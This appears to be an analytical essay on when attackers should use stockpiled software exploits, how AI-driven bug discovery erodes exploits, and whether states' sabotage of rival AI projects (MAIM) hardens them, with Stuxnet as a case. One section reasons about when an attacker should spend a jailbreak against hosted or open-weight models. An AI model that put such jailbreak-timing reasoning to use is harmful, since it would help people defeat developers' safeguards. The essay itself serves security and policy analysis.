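Axelrod and Iliev expected the growing market for exploits to encourage more searching for vulnerabilities. This would make each unused exploit less likely to stay usable, lower its price and lead its owner to use it sooner. Language models could plausibly have the same effect, but this is an inference from Axelrod and Iliev's model and nobody has observed it.

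Suppose an exploit's chance of surviving a year in which it is used (S) is always half its chance of surviving a year in which it is not (P), as in one of Axelrod and Iliev's examples. If P falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the lowest stakes at which the owner should strike fall from 3 to 1, and the exploit's value falls by 30%, from 5.77 to 4.05. Before the fall, the owner would have let a third of years pass without striking, but should now strike at the first opportunity.

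Most of the loss in value comes from lower stealth. If only stealth (S) fell, from 0.4 to 0.15, the exploit would be worth 4.48 and the best threshold would still be 3. The fall in persistence reduces the value by only another 0.43, but it leads the attacker to use the exploit sooner. It is reasonable to assume both fall together, because an outsider who finds and reports the flaw ends the exploit whether or not its owner has used it.

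There is good evidence that independent discovery became more common in 2026. In *Significant raise of reports* (2026), wtarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, wrote that duplicate reports of bugs from different people were arriving daily, which had never happened before. Lang (2026), of the software company Red Hat, described independent groups using language models to find the same flaw during its embargo. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) wrote that perhaps a third of valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, were reported more than once. These are maintainers' impressions, and nobody has yet repeated Ablon and Bogart's study with recent exploits.

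People are also reporting old flaws more often. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, measured how often people reported severe flaws at least ten years old. Among flaws of known age, the monthly rate from July to October 2026 was 6 to 11 times that of 2025. Long-lived flaws make a stockpile valuable, so some secret exploits have probably stopped working.

A rough estimate of P for flaws that AI can find comes from *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), in which seven models searched parts of the Windows kernel. Of 248 findings, counted separately for each model, 110 still crashed a version of Windows released nine months later. If flaws disappear at a steady rate, that gives a P of about 0.34 a year. Up to 27 findings may reflect fixes that were public before the model's training ended, and leaving them out raises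 the estimate to about 0.4. The findings were crashes rather than working exploits, so the estimate is loose, but it is much lower than the 0.87 from Ablon and Bogart's data.

The evidence that attackers have started to hurry is weaker. Google counted more zero-days in 2026, which is consistent with attackers hurrying, but the count would also rise if they were finding more flaws.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares large US firms that had early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws, with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. The US firms more than doubled their disclosures relative to the others. The share of the US firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%, but the number of exploited flaws did not change.

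So attackers did not visibly rush to use stockpiled exploits against these firms before the firms' engineers found the flaws. Mosk's data cover only a few months and only detected attacks. The number of attacks could also have stayed the same because attackers had fewer working exploits left but used each one sooner.

### How one attack costs other attackers their exploits

An attacker who gets caught can also ruin exploits that belong to others. Herr and colleagues mention five serious flaws exploited by hacking tools leaked from the US National Security Agency. Before the leak, somebody had detected attacks through one of them, and the developer of the affected software had patched it. The researchers caution against generalising from five flaws, since nobody outside the agency knows how many others it held.

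Suppose two attackers hold the same exploit, and its persistence would be 0.9 if only one of them had it. If the other attacker strikes in two years out of three, and half of those strikes lead to a fix, the exploit has a one-in-three chance of being lost this way each year, which lowers its persistence to 0.6. With S again at half of P, the best threshold falls from 3 to 2 and the value from 6.52 to 4.87. This loss occurs even if neither attacker knows about the other, but an attacker who suspects that others hold the exploit has a reason to use it first.

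After an attack is publicised, defenders may search for the same type of mistake elsewhere, as the finder of the second Langflow flaw did. That lowers the persistence (P) of similar exploits and gives their holders a reason to use them soon. But defenders may instead improve their monitoring, which mainly lowers stealth (S). If P stays at 0.8 and S falls from 0.7 to 0.1, the best threshold for using an exploit rises from 1 to 3, so the attacker should wait for a better occasion.

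Publicity therefore reduces the value of other attackers' exploits whether companies respond by looking for flaws or by improving their monitoring, but it may bring attacks forward or delay them. Companies did both after the Hugging Face intrusion, so the model gives no clear prediction about timing. Searching for related flaws is still worthwhile for defenders, but it is safer to improve monitoring at the same time.

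### Counting the cost of getting caught

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that the stakes in Axelrod and Iliev's model are too vague to use. In a polarised political climate, officials may consider every situation high-stakes. They also point out that tomorrow's stakes usually depend on today's, and that the model has no explicit term for losses such as the diplomatic damage from reports that the US had tapped Chancellor Merkel's phone.

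Their own model drops the stakes and the threshold and asks for the best time, τ, to use the exploit:

V(τ) = P^τ w^τ G(τ) + Σ w^t [E[G(t)] S^(t−τ) + E[L(t)] (1 − S^(t−τ))], summed over all t after τ.

Here G(t) is the gain at time t, L(t) is the loss once the victim has discovered the attack (a negative number), and E is the expected value. The first term is the gain at the moment of use. The sum adds later gains while the exploit stays hidden and later losses after the victim discovers it.

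If gains and losses are constant, the attacker should strike at once or never, because no better occasion will come. Suppose an attacker gains 5 a year while the attack is hidden and loses 1 a year after discovery, with S at 0.5 and w at 0.9. Striking now brings expected gains of about 9.1 and expected losses of about 8.2, so the attacker should strike. If the attacker instead loses 1.2 a year after discovery, expected losses rise to 9.8 and the attacker should never strike. A government that can slightly increase attackers' losses after discovery might therefore prevent some attacks altogether. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, by contrast, an attacker always strikes eventually if the exploit lasts.

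Paulson and Griffin also let the gain move up or down by a fixed step in each period. In one simulation, the best time to use the exploit was usually the last of ten periods with steps of 5, and near the start with steps of 50. They conclude that large steps, which make future gains more uncertain, favour early use and that small steps favour late use. In their Stuxnet example, however, larger steps made immediate use less likely to be best.

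The simulations calculate the best time to use an exploit from the whole sequence of gains, which a real attacker can't know in advance. The formula also multiplies only the first gain by the chance that the exploit survives the wait, so it counts later gains even if the exploit stopped working before its first use. Correcting the formula would not change the rule for constant gains and losses, but it could change Paulson and Griffin's finding that persistence had little influence on timing.

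### Targets that react and targets that never patch

Both papers treat stealth and persistence as fixed and leave a model in which attacker and defender both act to future work. In practice, a defender who expects a crisis can watch more closely while it lasts. Stealth would then be lowest when the attacker most wants to strike, which might be a reason to attack before the crisis begins.

An exploit can also remain useful against some targets after it is discovered. Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. Ablon and Bogart describe "immortal" vulnerabilities in products whose vendors no longer issue updates. Against such targets, an exploit may be almost as likely to keep working after it is used (S) as it would be if held back (P), even once the attack is public.

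Stealth thus depends on the victim as well as the exploit. A criminal who will settle for any unpatched server loses little by attacking early. An intelligence service that wants access to one well-run ministry may lose its only way in, because the ministry will probably install the patch. Axelrod and Iliev make a similar point about Chinese espionage, which continued after many discoveries because many targets did not keep up with patches. Attackers therefore lose the most from an attack becoming public when they need access to a target that patches promptly.

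### Whether a jailbreak is used up in the same way

Outsiders can't measure how long jailbreaks last, so they have to estimate this from what is known about how developers repair models. Persistence is probably low for a hosted chatbot, because developers often replace models and adjust classifiers, and any such change may stop a prompt from working even if nobody has reported it. Stealth may also be low, because every attempt passes through the developer's servers and the developer can block a prompt for all users at once.

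When P and S are both low, the gap between them is small and saving the jailbreak achieves little. In the die example, a P of 0.3 and an S of 0.1 give a value of 3.85, and using the jailbreak is worthwhile at any stakes above 0.7. So the attacker should use it straight away, even though this will probably get it blocked.

An attacker may also be able to replace a lost exploit. Someone who can get a blocked prompt working again in ten minutes loses at most ten minutes' work, however useful the original was. A universal jailbreak that takes an expert many hours to find is more like a zero-day, and its owner has a better reason to save it. Automated jailbreaking weakens that reason by making replacements easier to find.

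Attackers can lose more than one prompt when one of them uses a jailbreak. A repair like the one Peng and colleagues built from a single example would also block most close variants, including some that other people might have been saving. If a jailbreak was hard to find and the developer is watching, trying it on something minor first is a mistake, because the developer may block it before it does serious harm.

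An attacker loses nothing by using a jailbreak early against a downloaded open-weight model, because the copy never changes unless its owner changes it. P and S are therefore both 1. In the die example, such a jailbreak would be worth 35, nearly three times the highest value in the table, and the attacker could use it every year.

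## Whether sabotaging a rival's AI project hardens it

A state that sabotages another state's AI project may use up an exploit, as in the timing model. It also shows the victim that the project needs better protection. Better protection would weaken attempts to restrain AI development by threatening sabotage, because the threat works only while projects remain easy to damage.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

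In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang published "Superintelligence Strategy". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. A state that alone had it might dominate every other state, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore expect great powers to sabotage any rival that comes close to building it, and think that a state expecting sabotage has less reason to try. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

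In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis describes an escalation ladder that runs from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. The target can back down at any step, and the attacker can try milder measures first to find out whether they are enough.

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens action before a rival finishes its project. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to US efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Its main example of a project worth stopping is AI research carried out by AI systems without people. Hendrycks and Khoja expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for a rival to notice and interfere.

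Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that such a standoff is stable only if each state can see what the other is doing, can sabotage it, and has time to do so before the other makes a dangerous advance. Security at AI projects must also fall within a narrow range, strong enough to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing models but weak enough for rival governments to spy on the projects and damage them.

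If a strike delays a rival's AI project without ending it, the attacker must be able to strike again, perhaps several times, against a victim that now expects an attack.

### How a strike could defeat itself

Barnett and Scher ask whether repeated sabotage is possible. If attackers use up their methods while defences improve, they may eventually run out, and the standoff would then collapse.

A strike would also strengthen the case for spending on protection. Companies have reacted strongly to incidents that did far less damage than a hostile government would intend, and a government whose project had been attacked could add money and intelligence that companies lack. Many specialists already want more protection. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports a ranking of possible security improvements by more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government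 and civil society, who put a national strategy for deterring theft or sabotage of AI assets first in importance. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from its recommendations. Since specialists want this protection before any known strike on a leading AI project, a strike might speed up hardening that would happen anyway.

Wildeford and Delaney also point out, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, that a developer can rebuild a destroyed data centre or continue training elsewhere. Advances in distributed computing may let it spread the work over many sites, and a military project could go underground. Abecassis adds that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to the last good version. An attack on hardware would have to reach different kinds of machines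 run by different organisations, and the victim might switch off the power before the attack spread far.

He also took part in exercises in which teams played the US and Chinese governments and often sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both sides, but no espionage, cyberattack or physical strike stopped AI development in the exercises he saw. He admits that the sample is small, and an exercise can only reproduce what its designers believe about sabotage. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* notes that the debate over MAIM has concentrated on political credibility, although nobody knows how hard AI development is to sabotage.

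### Why large projects may stay vulnerable

The opposing case rests partly on how hard it is to replace a large AI data centre. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) reports estimates from researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory that one Indiana site, which Amazon built for Anthropic, draws about 751 megawatts and has the equivalent of some 471,000 high-end processors. The most densely packed equipment needs liquid cooling, and older data centres can't run it without being rebuilt, so a developer that loses such a site can't just rent ordinary server space.

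Hendrycks and Khoja argue that large AI data centres give off too much heat to bury easily. They also think the supply of advanced chips is fragile enough that a powerful state could interrupt it for months or years, which would slow rebuilding. According to a 2025 report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, relatively cheap attacks could disable the best US data centres for months.

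These arguments are stronger for the next few years than for the long run. *Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper introduced below, notes that better algorithms and chips reduce the need for huge sites, and that strikes on data centres do little to stop those improvements. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that observing a rival's progress is harder than the proposal acknowledges. A satellite can find a data centre but can't show what the model inside can do.

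The attacker may only want delay, though. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to delay superintelligence for some years, until states can agree on limits and check that others keep them. They add that hardening takes money and staff from research, even if no attack comes. Abecassis thinks delay is too weak a threat to deter a government that believes AI will decide whether it dominates or is dominated. Both points can be true, because sabotage may slow a state it fails to deter.

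How much a delay matters also depends on how far apart the rivals are. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States when they wrote. On that estimate, a six-month delay to the leading US project could erase the lead, even if the project recovered completely.

### How much delay repeated strikes could cause

Suppose the first strike delays a project by six months, and hardening reduces the effect of each later strike to a constant share, r, of the previous one's. The total delay from an unlimited series of strikes is then 6/(1 − r) months.

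| Effect retained from one strike to the next | Delay after three strikes | Limit, however many strikes follow |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14.6 months | 30 months |
| 50% | 10.5 months | 12 months |
| 20% | 7.4 months | 7.5 months |

If each strike delays the project half as long as the one before, three strikes achieve almost all the delay that sabotage ever can. That would give an attacker enough time to negotiate an agreement if it needed ten months, but not if it needed two years.

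Hardening can itself delay a project. If a project would take 24 months at one large site but runs at 80% of that speed when dispersed, it takes 30 months, so dispersal adds six months, as much as the first strike. But if distributed training improves until dispersal barely slows the project, the attacker loses this benefit as well. All these figures are assumptions, since nobody has published a measured value of r for an AI project.

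### Stuxnet and Iran's recovery

The closest historical test is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Enriched uranium can fuel a reactor or, at high enrichment, a bomb. Most analysts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, although neither has officially confirmed its role. A security company in Belarus found the worm in June 2010.

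The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, inferred from inspectors' reports that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. That fits the estimate in Abecassis's essay, published by MIRI, that Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. The replacements are only indirect evidence of Stuxnet's effect, because centrifuges of this type often broke down without sabotage.

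Estimates of the delay vary widely. The New York Times reported in 2012 that officials in the Obama administration put it at 18 months to two years. The institute thought the worm had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed Iran's accumulation of enriched uranium. Ivanka Barzashka, writing in the RUSI Journal in 2013, called the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive, and suggested that the attack might even have benefited Iran on balance.

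Part of this disagreement is about what to measure. Measured by output, Iran recovered very quickly, since it replaced the lost machines within months and its production of enriched uranium kept growing in 2010. Comparing Natanz with the larger plant Iran might otherwise have had gives a longer delay. That comparison requires guessing how fast Iran would have expanded without the attack, and Iran also had many technical problems of its own.

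Scholars also disagree about what the attackers gained from Stuxnet. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, concluded in 2013 that it had been difficult to build and showed that cyberattacks give strong states a marginal advantage over weaker ones. In 2017 Rebecca Slayton estimated that it had very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. But she thought both sides valued the outcome so highly that cost probably had little influence on their decisions. If she is right, a government alarmed by a rival's AI project may accept losing an expensive exploit in exchange for a modest delay to the project.

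### Whether Stuxnet hardened Iran

Iran probably put its best-protected enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain because it feared air strikes. The plant can't have been a response to Stuxnet, because Western leaders revealed it in September 2009, nine months before anyone publicly identified the worm, and Iran had started building it years earlier.

Iran created new bodies for cyber defence after 2010, but it is hard to tell how much Stuxnet caused this, because the government also wanted tighter control of the internet after the mass protests of 2009. The results were mixed at best. Flame, a spying program, remained undiscovered on Iranian computers until 2012. An explosion wrecked a centrifuge assembly building at Natanz in 2020, and another attack damaged the plant's power supply in 2021. Attackers who changed their methods were evidently able to repeat the sabotage for more than a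 decade.

The later attacks had clearer effects on Iran's behaviour. Days after the 2021 attack, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, closer to weapons grade than before. It also moved some centrifuge production underground. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed several of its nuclear sites, including Fordow. Sabotage had not made those sites safe from attack or ended the dispute. However, the bombing had many other causes and can't be attributed to hardening.

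Iran may also have retaliated. Its 2012 attack on Saudi Aramco came two years after the discovery of Stuxnet, and hackers linked to Iran flooded the websites of US banks with traffic. In a leaked 2013 memo, the US National Security Agency described the bank attacks as retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear programme and noted that Iran had learned from an April 2012 attack on its own oil industry. Sanctions were tightening in the same period, so Stuxnet is one of several plausible provocations.

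Iran is an imperfect analogy for an AI rivalry between the United States and China. It was much weaker than its attackers and had trouble importing parts, whereas either of those countries could spend far more on defence and retaliation. The same degree of disruption might also delay an AI project for less time, because developers can keep copies of a model in several places, while Iran had to build each replacement centrifuge. An attack that destroyed chips and power equipment would be closer to the Iranian case.

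### When only missiles are left

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that good protection could make deterrence more dangerous. A leading project might use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix its own flaws, and keep saboteurs out with better surveillance and physical security. If covert interference and cyberattacks stopped working, a rival that still wanted to stop the project could only threaten missile strikes. The paper calls this a "dangerously unstable situation". One state might fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed the most advanced model was in training there, and the other might respond with nuclear weapons. Hiding projects would make this mistake more likely.

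This could happen even though the defence works. Suppose a damaging cyberattack does 1 unit of harm and a missile strike does 50. Before hardening, the chance of a damaging cyberattack is 50% and the chance of a missile strike is 1%, so the expected harm is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. Hardening reduces the chance of a damaging cyberattack to 10% but raises the chance of a missile strike to 3%. The expected harm is now 0.1 + 1.5 = 1.6, so the rivalry has become more dangerous even though the project suffers far fewer successful attacks. If hardening left the chance of a missile strike at 1%, the expected harm would fall to 0.6.

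If hardening blocks sabotage, a rival may well not escalate to a missile strike, because threats of one are hard to believe. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US nuclear policy, which allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on a US data centre would be an even greater provocation, and China's leaders might risk American domination rather than nuclear war. Hardening would then prevent sabotage without causing a strike, but both states would lose a way to restrain each other, which anyone who mainly fears loss of control over AI would not regard as safe.

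Abecassis also warns that attackers who can't stop the project may threaten things unrelated to AI, so that the rival has too much to lose by continuing. Deterrence based on such threats tends to be less stable than deterrence based on the ability to make the project fail.

### Whether states would agree to remain vulnerable

Two replies beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay defend the proposal. The first writer, evidently a co-author of "Superintelligence Strategy", says states could agree on clearer limits through continuing talks. The second accepts much of the criticism, including that a determined state could disperse, conceal and harden its computing. This writer adds that threatening all-out retaliation for sabotage would be "effective hardening", since it protects a site without changing the building, and considers such a threat plausible but destabilising.

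According to the second reply, states must therefore choose to stay vulnerable. They could keep their computing in a few places, disclose how much they have, and forgo some kinds of protection. A state could also enforce part of this alone by threatening to attack any large underground data centre. That threat might deter a rival from building one, but if it failed, it would lead to the physical strike that the arrangement was meant to avoid.

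Barnett and Scher cite the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a precedent for agreed vulnerability. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that neither could expect to survive a nuclear war unharmed. Barnett and Scher suggest that states might similarly ban data centres in bunkers or on submarines. Software security is harder to inspect than missile defences and bunkers, which are partly visible, and it has legitimate uses that nobody would want to give up. A flaw left open for a rival government may also be open to a criminal group or a third state. Agreements limiting where data centres may be built therefore look more practical than agreements limiting how well operators may protect the software.

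Even those would require trust or inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections. Abecassis calls an earlier version of this argument circular, because a state needs to see a rival's project before it can credibly threaten to attack it at the right moment. Spying could provide enough information at first, but hardening a project against sabotage will usually make it harder to spy on too.

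### Strikes and plans in 2026

On 1 March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran attacked Amazon Web Services data centres. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* reports that drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, says all three were struck and forced offline, disrupting banking and payments. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* says it is unclear whether Iran meant to hit the Bahrain site in March, and cites a report of another strike on an Amazon site there on 1 April. It calls the March attacks the first deliberate wartime targeting of commercial data centres.

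Iran later threatened a $30 billion data centre in the Emirates that belongs to Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure project, but Help Net Security reports that the strike did not happen.

These were attacks on commercial cloud services in a war that had already begun, so they reveal little about whether a state would risk starting a war to delay a rival's AI. They do show that cheap drones can put a data centre out of action. Eight days later, *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) urged governments to spread data centres out and protect them as critical infrastructure. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) argues that Iran tried and failed to create hesitation about the Emirates' AI plans. Advice to disperse is weaker evidence of hardening than completed construction, and it will take years to see how much operators move.

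American analysts have also begun to discuss sabotage of China's AI more openly. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes for the Washington research institute CNAS, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes as writing that cyberattacks on a rival's AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", while missiles and bombs would carry the most risk of escalation. If he is right, hardening removes safer options such as cyberattacks before it removes the more dangerous ones.

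The report's recommendations are less aggressive than TechRadar's headline suggests. CNAS advises the US government to run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene against a Chinese AGI project, and to keep AGI on the agenda of its talks with China. The two countries' leaders had discussed AI in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. An exercise would be more informative if it continued after the first strike and let the team playing China disperse or harden its project, or retaliate, before the American team could strike again.
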